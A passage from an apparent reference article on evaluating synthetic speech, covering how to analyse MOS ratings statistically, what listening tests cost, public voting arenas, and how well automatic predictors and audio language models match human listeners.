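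Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, agree that single ratings have only an order, but they find a flaw in the usual remedy, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which the 2007 paper used and Cooper and colleagues recommend. The test subtracts the ratings in each pair and ranks the differences. Ranking a change from 3 to 5 above a change from 1 to 2 already assumes that the steps are comparable. It was still the most common test for comparing two conditions in the 94 papers that Syiem and Velloso reviewed. The Friedman test avoids the problem by ranking each judge's ratings without subtracting them, but it ignores how large the differences are, so it may miss some.

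The arguments for reporting means are mostly practical. Camp and colleagues note that many statisticians dispute the rule against averaging ordinal ratings, and that standard statistical methods often work even when their assumptions are violated. Means can also be reported with confidence intervals, which P.800 recommends. But Syiem and Velloso cite work showing that averaging ordinal ratings can produce false differences, hide real ones and even reverse the order of two groups.

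Researchers can check whether the dispute matters for a particular result by comparing the share of each system's ratings at or above each step of the scale. If one system has the larger share at every step, it has the higher mean whatever the distances between the labels. If each system leads at some steps, the winner can depend on those distances, and researchers should publish the full counts. In the invented ratings at the start of this reference, system B had more 5s than system A (50% against 20%) but fewer ratings of 4 or above (60% against 90%), which is why making "excellent" worth 6 reversed their order.

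Cumulative link mixed models avoid the choice between means and ranks. They assume that each judge has a private impression on a continuous scale and that four thresholds divide it into the five labels:

log-odds of a rating of k or lower = threshold k − system's effect − judge's effect

The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so "excellent" can be further from "good" than "good" is from "fair". The judge's effect accounts for how strict each judge is, and so also for the clustering of ratings by judge. In the simulations reported in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021), these models detected small differences better than methods that treat ratings as evenly spaced, especially when ratings varied a lot. The standard version gives every judge the same spacing between thresholds, so it doesn't correct for people who avoid the ends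 of the scale. Few researchers use these models. Syiem and Velloso found ten such analyses, against 71 that used some form of analysis of variance, which compares means.

### Are the usual intervals too narrow anyway?

Yasuda and Toda, in *Analysis of mean opinion scores in subjective evaluation of synthetic speech* (2023), argue that the usual confidence intervals would be too narrow even if every rating were independent. The formula assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is only approximately true for small samples and lopsided ratings. They tested the formula on artificial ratings, 80% of which were the highest possible score and the rest the lowest.

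| Margin on a five-point scale | Ratings needed by the usual formula | Ratings really needed | Ratings needed by Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.3 | 109 | 120 | 328 |
| ±0.1 | 983 | 1,000 | 2,951 |
| ±0.05 | 3,934 | 3,920 | 11,804 |

Hoeffding's inequality gives a guaranteed limit without assuming anything about the shape of the ratings' distribution, so it requires about three times as many ratings. It still assumes the ratings are independent, so it doesn't protect against clustering.

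Yasuda and Toda are right that the usual formula gives too few ratings, but the shortfall is small, at 9% for a margin of ±0.3 and 2% for ±0.1. By contrast, Google's MOS tests needed about eight times as many ratings because of their clusters. The totals are also too high for ordinary tests, because the artificial ratings had a standard deviation of 1.6, while those in the 2007 Blizzard data had one of about 1 or less. With a standard deviation of 1, a margin of ±0.1 takes about 384 independent ratings.

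Their rule that two systems differ reliably only if their intervals don't overlap, which requires a gap of twice the margin, is too strict. For two independent scores with equal margins, a gap of 1.4 times the margin is enough, or 0.14 when each margin is 0.1. Their broader conclusion still holds. Among 175 systems with an average of 227 ratings each, neighbours in the ranking were too close to separate by any of the methods.

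The usual interval can also extend past the end of the scale. If nine judges give a voice 5 on a five-point scale and one gives it 4, the mean is 4.9 and the interval runs from 4.67 to 5.13. Hoßfeld and colleagues say that cutting the interval off at 5 is not a valid fix. They recommend methods that treat each rating as a number of successes out of four, so that a 5 counts as four successes and a 4 as three. The ten ratings here then make 39 successes out of 40, which gives an interval from 4.47 to just under 5.

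### Testing many pairs

False alarms become more likely as the number of pairs grows, just as they do with more age groups. If five systems were equally good and the ten pairwise tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. For 11 systems and 55 pairs, it would be 94%. Wester and colleagues therefore want researchers to correct for the number of comparisons. Cooper and colleagues warn that the Bonferroni correction can hide real differences, and they also accept a single test of all the factors followed by pairwise comparisons.

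The Holm–Bonferroni method, used in *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025), misses fewer real differences than Bonferroni and gives the same protection against false positives. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxes the threshold after each one that passes. Suppose three comparisons have p-values of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.040. Bonferroni compares all of them with 0.05 / 3 = 0.017, so only the smallest passes. Holm–Bonferroni compares them in turn with 0.05 / 3, 0.05 / 2 and 0.05, so all three pass.

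Researchers can also plan fewer comparisons. A paper that claims only that its new voice beats four rivals needs four tests, not the ten needed to compare every pair. Researchers have to choose the comparisons in advance, as with age groups.

### A reporting list

Many papers leave out details that readers need to check any of this. The first six rows below give the minimum that Cooper and colleagues say a paper should state about a listening test. The other rows come from the rest of their advice.

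| What to report | Error that it can expose |
|---|---|
| Number of judges | A score that reflects the habits of a few people |
| Number of samples per system | A win that depends on a few lucky sentences |
| Number of ratings per sample | Together with the rows above, a margin that counts 20 ratings by one judge as 20 independent ones |
| Statistical test | A gap that chance could explain, or a significant pair picked from dozens |
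| Exact question | A claim about naturalness based on a question about quality |
| Range and steps of the scale | A difference that comes from half-point steps |
| Who the judges were and how the researchers screened them | A panel that can't hear the fault, or one chosen because it disliked synthetic voices |
| Every system in the test | A MOS copied from another paper, or a good score earned beside terrible rivals |
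| Where the test sentences came from | Sentences that the system saw in training, or that avoid the problem it claims to solve |
| Speakers and volume | A preference for a pleasant speaker or a louder clip |
| Whether scores came from people or a program | A predicted MOS presented as listeners' opinion |

The first three rows allow a reader to work out the number of ratings per judge. If 30 judges rated 100 samples per system and each sample got six ratings, each judge gave every system 20 ratings on average. But the list doesn't require researchers to say whether their errors allow for this, and a reader can't calculate ρ from averages. An invented report could close the gap in a few lines:

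"Thirty native speakers each rated 20 samples from both systems for naturalness, from 1 to 5 in whole steps. The new voice scored 4.12 and the other system 3.95, a difference of 0.17 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.29, from a cluster bootstrap by judge)."

Publishing the anonymous ratings is better still, because anyone can then rerun the analysis. *Enabling the replicability of speech synthesis perceptual evaluations* (Le Maguer, Lecorvé and colleagues, 2025) presents a free platform called replikant. It packages the samples, the pages that judges saw, the settings and the database of answers, so that another team can repeat the test with new judges.

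## What a sound test costs, and cheaper substitutes

In a widely spoken language, a listening test with 30 judges costs a few hundred dollars. Chiang and colleagues paid each judge on Prolific $10 to rate 200 short clips, or 5 cents a rating. With their default instructions, the job took 43 minutes on average, so judges earned about $14 an hour. With other instructions, hourly pay ranged from $11.54 to $18.75, depending on how long the judges took.

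That last figure is below the $12 an hour that Prolific recommends but above its minimum of $8. Prolific also charges researchers a fee on top of the judges' pay, usually 33.3% for academic and non-profit customers and 42.8% for companies. Usercall's *Prolific Cost*, a commercial guide to the 2026 prices, still uses the 42.8% figure. MobLab's *How Study Costs and Service Fees are Calculated* gives the rates of another recruiting site, which also has an $8 minimum and adds a fee, but recommends $10 an hour.

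The table estimates the cost of five tests at $14 an hour, assuming 13 seconds per rating (as in Chiang and colleagues' test), 20 seconds per choice between two clips, and five minutes per judge for instructions and checks. The three MOS tests use the same 200 clips, 50 per system.

| Test | Judges | Answers | Pay | Total with academic fee | Total with company fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOS, each judge rates all 200 clips | 9 | 1,800 | $101 | $134 | $144 |
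| MOS, each judge rates 50 clips | 36 | 1,800 | $132 | $176 | $188 |
| MOS, each judge rates all 200 clips | 30 | 6,000 | $335 | $447 | $478 |
| Every pair of seven systems, 100 choices per pair | 42 | 2,100 | $212 | $283 | $303 |
| Every pair of seven systems, 384 choices per pair | 168 | 8,064 | $823 | $1,097 | $1,176 |

The test with 36 judges is the best value among the MOS tests. If differences between judges account for a fifth of the variation in ratings, the 450 ratings of each system are equivalent to 42 independent ratings with nine judges and 136 with 36. The larger panel costs an academic team $42 more. Having 30 people rate all 200 clips costs $447 and yields the equivalent of 139 independent ratings, only three more than the 36-judge test, which costs $176.

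With 100 choices per pair, the paired test has a margin of error of about ten points, so a voice has to win roughly 60 to 40 for the preference to be distinguishable from chance. Reducing the margin to five points takes 384 choices and costs nearly four times as much. These totals exclude the researchers' time, and a day spent preparing the clips probably costs more than the cheapest test.

### Screening, experts and video

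Strict screening can cost more than the ratings. Chiang and colleagues paid $0.90 for each attempt at their qualifying test, which 29 of 90 people passed. At that pass rate, finding 36 judges would take 112 candidates and cost $101, compared with $90 for the ratings themselves. If researchers also pay for sessions that fail their checks, and a fifth of them fail, they need to buy a quarter more sessions than they use.

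Experts cost more per hour and often work more slowly. Graduate students spent about 257 hours comparing long image captions in 2024 and 2025. Before fees, that time would cost about $3,600 at $14 an hour, or $10,300 at a hypothetical expert rate of $40 an hour.

For some groups of listeners, the main obstacle is recruitment rather than money. *SOMOS* (2022), a collection of ratings of synthetic English, based workers' pay on the local minimum wage and still could not get enough ratings from Australia. A researcher who needs native speakers of a language with a few thousand speakers may find none on a recruiting site and have to look through schools or community groups.

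Judges can read a ten-word caption in a few seconds, but they have to watch a video in full at normal speed, because skimming it or speeding it up would change the timing they are supposed to rate. In the full-body matching test of the 2022 gesture challenge, judges gave about 8,900 answers, each after watching two ten-second videos. That is 49 hours of playback, or about $690 in pay before fees, not counting the time judges took to decide.

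### Crowdsourcing under P.808

The older telephone standard, P.800, calls for a controlled laboratory. P.808 lets people rate speech at home, on their own headphones and whenever they like. This saves the room, the equipment and the weeks of appointments, but researchers then have to check things that a laboratory would guarantee. *The INTERSPEECH 2020 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge* (2020), which reports a contest for programs that remove background noise, describes free software for the procedure:

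1. The judge takes a test of hearing, listening device and surroundings.
2. The judge rates a few training clips, which show the range of quality. The researchers don't use these answers to exclude anyone.
3. The judge rates a limited number of clips, to prevent fatigue.
4. Trapping questions among the clips expose people who answer without listening.

Letting judges start rating as soon as they qualified made collection about five times as fast as running a separate qualifying stage. To check the method, the organisers rated recordings that already had published laboratory scores. They then repeated the test on another day with a tenth as many ratings and almost entirely different judges, and got similar results. *Impact of the Number of Votes on the Reliability and Validity* (2020), by researchers preparing the standard, had also compared crowd scores with laboratory scores, using different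 numbers of votes. Both studies concern speech quality in general, so they are weaker evidence about whether a crowd can tell two excellent synthetic voices apart.

The checks also take up listening time. In *SOMOS*, 987 workers gave 395,318 ratings. For every ten synthetic clips, they rated one human recording and heard one clip in which the voice told them which score to select, so about a sixth of the clips were checks. At 5 cents a rating, the whole collection would cost about $20,000 before fees. The researchers couldn't enforce their requirement for native speakers and had to rely on workers ticking a box.

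Both projects recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Its *Closure FAQs* lists the site as permanently closed since 30 September 2026. Its *Pricing* page gives the old fee as 20%, or 40% for tasks with ten or more workers, so new tests will cost more than older budgets suggest. Of the 18 papers in Chiang and colleagues' survey that named a crowdsourcing platform, 11 had used Mechanical Turk, and nobody can now repeat those tests with the same pool of workers. Americans on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific gave very different scores to the same clips, so a repeat on another site could change the result even if the voices and questions stayed the same.

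### Public voting sites

A developer can also consult a website where listeners have already compared many voices. TTS Arena's *Introduction* gives two reasons for ranking voices by public vote. Counting wrongly transcribed words shows whether speech is intelligible but not whether it sounds alive, and mean opinion scores come from small laboratory panels. (Many panels now work online.)

On TTS Arena, a visitor hears two anonymous systems read the same text, picks the one that sounds more human, and only then learns their names. According to TTS Arena's *Voting*, voters need an account at least 30 days old on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Votes on sentences that visitors type themselves don't count towards the ranking, so fans can't raise a favourite system's rank by choosing sentences that suit it. Software also looks for groups of accounts that vote together and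 removes their votes. These rules limit cheating, but the voters are people interested in AI voices and probably include few older people.

According to TTS Arena's *Ranking*, a system appears in the ranking after 100 votes and counts as preliminary until it has 300. For a system that wins about half its comparisons, 100 independent votes give a margin of about 70 Elo points, and 300 give about 40. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model and sorts systems by the lower ends of their confidence intervals. A new voice at 1,560 ± 70 therefore ranks below an established one at 1,520 ± 15, although the new voice is probably better. A developer looking for the best voice needs the ratings and margins as well as the order.

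Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems, runs two larger arenas. The public can vote in them, but most of the published ratings come from a paid panel, according to the firm's *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. For English, the firm screens the panel for native speakers living in the USA or UK, and it compares the panel's rankings with the public's as a check. Listeners choose between two clips of the same text, matched for volume, and cannot call a tie.

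In the Provider Voice Arena, each system speaks with up to eight of its vendor's own voices, divided between men and women and between American and British accents. The firm that runs the arena picks voices that are prominent in the vendor's product, but vendors can ask for particular ones. A vendor with 100 voices can therefore enter its eight most appealing, and a customer who needs a different voice may be disappointed.

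The Controlled Voice Arena removes this advantage by having every system imitate the same recordings of professional speakers, eight in English and two in each of nine other languages. But it also tests how well a system copies a voice, which doesn't matter to a customer who will use a stock voice. Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), a Chinese financial news site, reported in September 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS ranked first in the world in this arena, with 1,177 points. The arena fixes one system's score at 1,000, so Alibaba's system should beat that one about 73% of the time. The score doesn't measure the quality of Alibaba's stock voices.

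Artificial Analysis' public voting page, *Speech Arena*, recommends a quiet room and good headphones but doesn't control either. It requires only three seconds of listening per clip, so a voter can miss a mispronounced word at the end. The firm generates each system's clips once and reuses them, so more votes will narrow the margin of error without correcting for clips that happen to be unusually good or bad for that system. The firm publishes 95% intervals but doesn't say whether they account for people who vote many times.

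Neither arena tests pronunciation, so Artificial Analysis runs a separate test for it. At least three reviewers judge nearly every clip and mark whether highlighted items, such as "Chapter XVII" or an email address, are pronounced correctly, with "yes", "no" or "I could not tell". The score is the share of "yes" among the yes and no answers, so 80 yeses, 15 noes and five uncertain answers give 80 / 95 = 84%.

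Voting becomes harder to sustain as languages and systems multiply. TTS Arena accepts only English, while Hugging Face's *Open TTS Leaderboard* (2026) focuses on open-source systems in many languages. When Hugging Face introduced the leaderboard, it remarked on how quickly developers are releasing such systems. A voting site would need 30,000 pairwise votes to include each of 20 systems in 300 votes per language across ten languages, and more with every release.

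### Programs that predict listeners' ratings

A MOS predictor is a program that estimates the score listeners would give a clip. Developers train it on clips that people have already rated, so it learns those raters' tendencies, including any gap between men's and women's ratings. Once trained, it can score thousands of clips for almost nothing.

Kusunoki, Ochiai and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences*, tested six predictors on speech enhancement systems, which clean up noisy recordings. For each pair of systems, they compared the panel's result (a win for either system or a tie) with the predictor's. A difference of 0.125 points or less counted as a tie. One dataset had five systems and the other 23.

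| Predictor | Main training material | Agreement with people, five systems | Agreement with people, 23 systems | Rank correlation, 23 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVERSA-Ext | Several kinds of speech | 62.0% | 76.8% | 0.938 |
| SCOREQ | Internet calls | 65.7% | 73.6% | 0.926 |
| Distill-MOS | Several kinds of speech | 49.4% | 73.1% | 0.755 |
| UTMOS | Synthetic speech | 9.4% | 72.8% | 0.902 |
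| NISQA | Internet calls | 40.9% | 67.1% | 0.702 |
| DNSMOS | Speech from noise-removal contests | 30.8% | 52.9% | 0.556 |

The best predictor disagreed with people on about 23% of pairs, even though its ranking of the 23 systems correlated with theirs at 0.938. Most disagreements involved ties. On the larger dataset, the predictors favored the system that people had rated worse in at most 7.6% of pairs, but made mistakes about ties in 20.8% to 40.4% of pairs. NISQA predicted a winner in 20.6% of pairs where people had found a tie, and a tie in only 4.0% where people had found a winner. A developer who relied on it would often report improvements that listeners don't notice.

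The 23% figure probably makes the predictors look slightly worse than they are. Kusunoki and colleagues didn't measure how often a second human panel would disagree with the first, and when Google reran its own listening tests, close comparisons often changed. The fixed threshold also counts a human difference of 0.12 as a tie and one of 0.13 as a win. But these problems can't explain UTMOS's result on the smaller dataset, where it agreed with people on only about one pair in ten. UTMOS was trained mainly on synthetic speech, and that dataset consists of real conversations recorded in echoing rooms.

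Averaging several predictors helped only sometimes. The average of all six agreed with people on 79.8% of pairs in the larger dataset and 40.8% in the smaller one. The best combination reached 83.1% on the larger dataset, but the researchers found it by comparing every combination with the human answers, which a developer without a panel can't do.

Kusunoki and colleagues also retrained the predictors on some clips from the target datasets. After training on 300 clips from the smaller dataset, Distill-MOS agreed with people on 98.8% of pairs when its training had covered the systems and speakers, but on only 44.2% when both were new. SCOREQ agreed with people on 85.9% of pairs when both were new. Each clip had eight ratings, so 300 clips would cost $120 in pay at 5 cents a rating, more than the $90 for all the ratings in the test with 36 judges. A developer with only one comparison to make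 would do better to spend the money on that test.

Retraining makes more sense for a language that existing predictors handle badly. *KOMOS* (2026), which presents a predictor for Korean, found that the first version of UTMOS gave good Korean voices low scores within a narrow range. Its 5,000 ratings of 1,000 Korean clips came from 29 native speakers and would cost $250 in pay at the same rate. On 100 clips kept out of training, the rank correlation with listeners was 0.703 for the first UTMOS, 0.767 for the second and 0.900 for KOMOS. The test clips came from the same collection as the training clips, and some were deliberately damaged, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The result doesn't show how well KOMOS would rank voices from newer systems.

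Ratings from separate tests can't simply be pooled, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UrgentMOS*, convert ratings into preferences between clips from the same dataset. They also train their program to reproduce 14 automatic measures besides human MOS, five of which are the outputs of other predictors (DNSMOS, UTMOS, Distill-MOS, NISQA and SCOREQ). This supplies far more training material than human ratings could, but the program may also learn the older predictors' mistakes, so its agreement with UTMOS is weak evidence that both are right.

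A program can also have a low average error and still predict human scores poorly. Trofimenko, Kocharyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks for Text-to-Speech Evaluation*, report that their program WhisperBert had a smaller squared error than UTMOS (0.161 against 0.242) but a much lower correlation with human scores (0.565 against 0.842). A program can keep its errors small by always guessing near the average score, as one of the team's other designs did. Correlation matters more when the goal is to rank systems.

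### Audio language models as judges

An audio language model accepts sound as well as text, so a developer can play it two clips and ask in plain words which is better, without training it on ratings. Trofimenko and colleagues tried this with 1,000 clean clips, each paired with a deliberately distorted copy. Their own specialised programs picked the clean clip 99.8% of the time, while the general model Qwen-Audio-Chat did so 76% of the time. When a related model, Qwen2-Audio, scored single clips, its accuracy was only 31.25%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did badly on single scores but acceptably on pairs. Newer models may detect such faults better.

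Models attract interest as substitutes for human judges because they are cheap. Gemini used about 1,400 tokens, the units model providers charge for, per comparison, and input tokens cost $0.15 per million. If nearly all the tokens were input, 2,100 comparisons would cost about 44 cents. Paying people to make the same number of choices costs $163 before checks and fees.

Specialised programs are less reliable when two clips are close in quality. On pairs made from the SOMOS ratings, Trofimenko and colleagues' best program matched the listeners' preference 73.7% of the time. Most of its errors came on pairs whose MOS values differed by less than 0.3, where people hardly agree with one another either. It also tended to miss short, quiet faults such as clicks, which may annoy a listener more than slightly flat intonation.

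### Which decisions need a panel

Cheap methods suit decisions where the differences are large or a mistake is easy to reverse. For instance, a developer who changes a voice every day needs to know when a change breaks it. Running the $176 listening test every night would cost about $64,000 a year, while a predictor costs almost nothing and rarely misses obvious damage.

| Decision | Cheapest method that is good enough | Precaution |
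|---|---|---|
| Has last night's change damaged the voice? | A predictor, on the same sentences every night | Have someone listen to the lowest-scoring clips and a few random ones |
| Which five of 20 trial versions deserve more work? | A predictor trained on similar speech | Keep any version that scores close to the fifth |
| Which commercial English voices are worth trying? | A public voting site | Try them on the company's own texts |
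| Is the new voice better than a close rival? | A panel, comparing pairs | Decide the number of judges in advance |
| Does the voice match a human speaker? | A panel, comparing it with recordings | Don't treat a lack of significant difference as proof |
| Will older callers or speakers of a small language like it? | A panel of those people | Allow extra time and money for finding them |
| Does the voice read doses and addresses correctly? | People who have the script | Ask about each item, not the whole clip |

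A team can use a predictor to cut 20 versions to two, then pay people only for the final comparison. At $14 an hour, 384 choices between the two versions cost $30 in pay. Five minutes of checks for each of 38 judges add $44, and the academic fee brings the total to about $100. Because each judge makes about ten choices, the true margin of error will be somewhat wider than five points, but unlike a predictor, the comparison directly measures whether people prefer the new voice.
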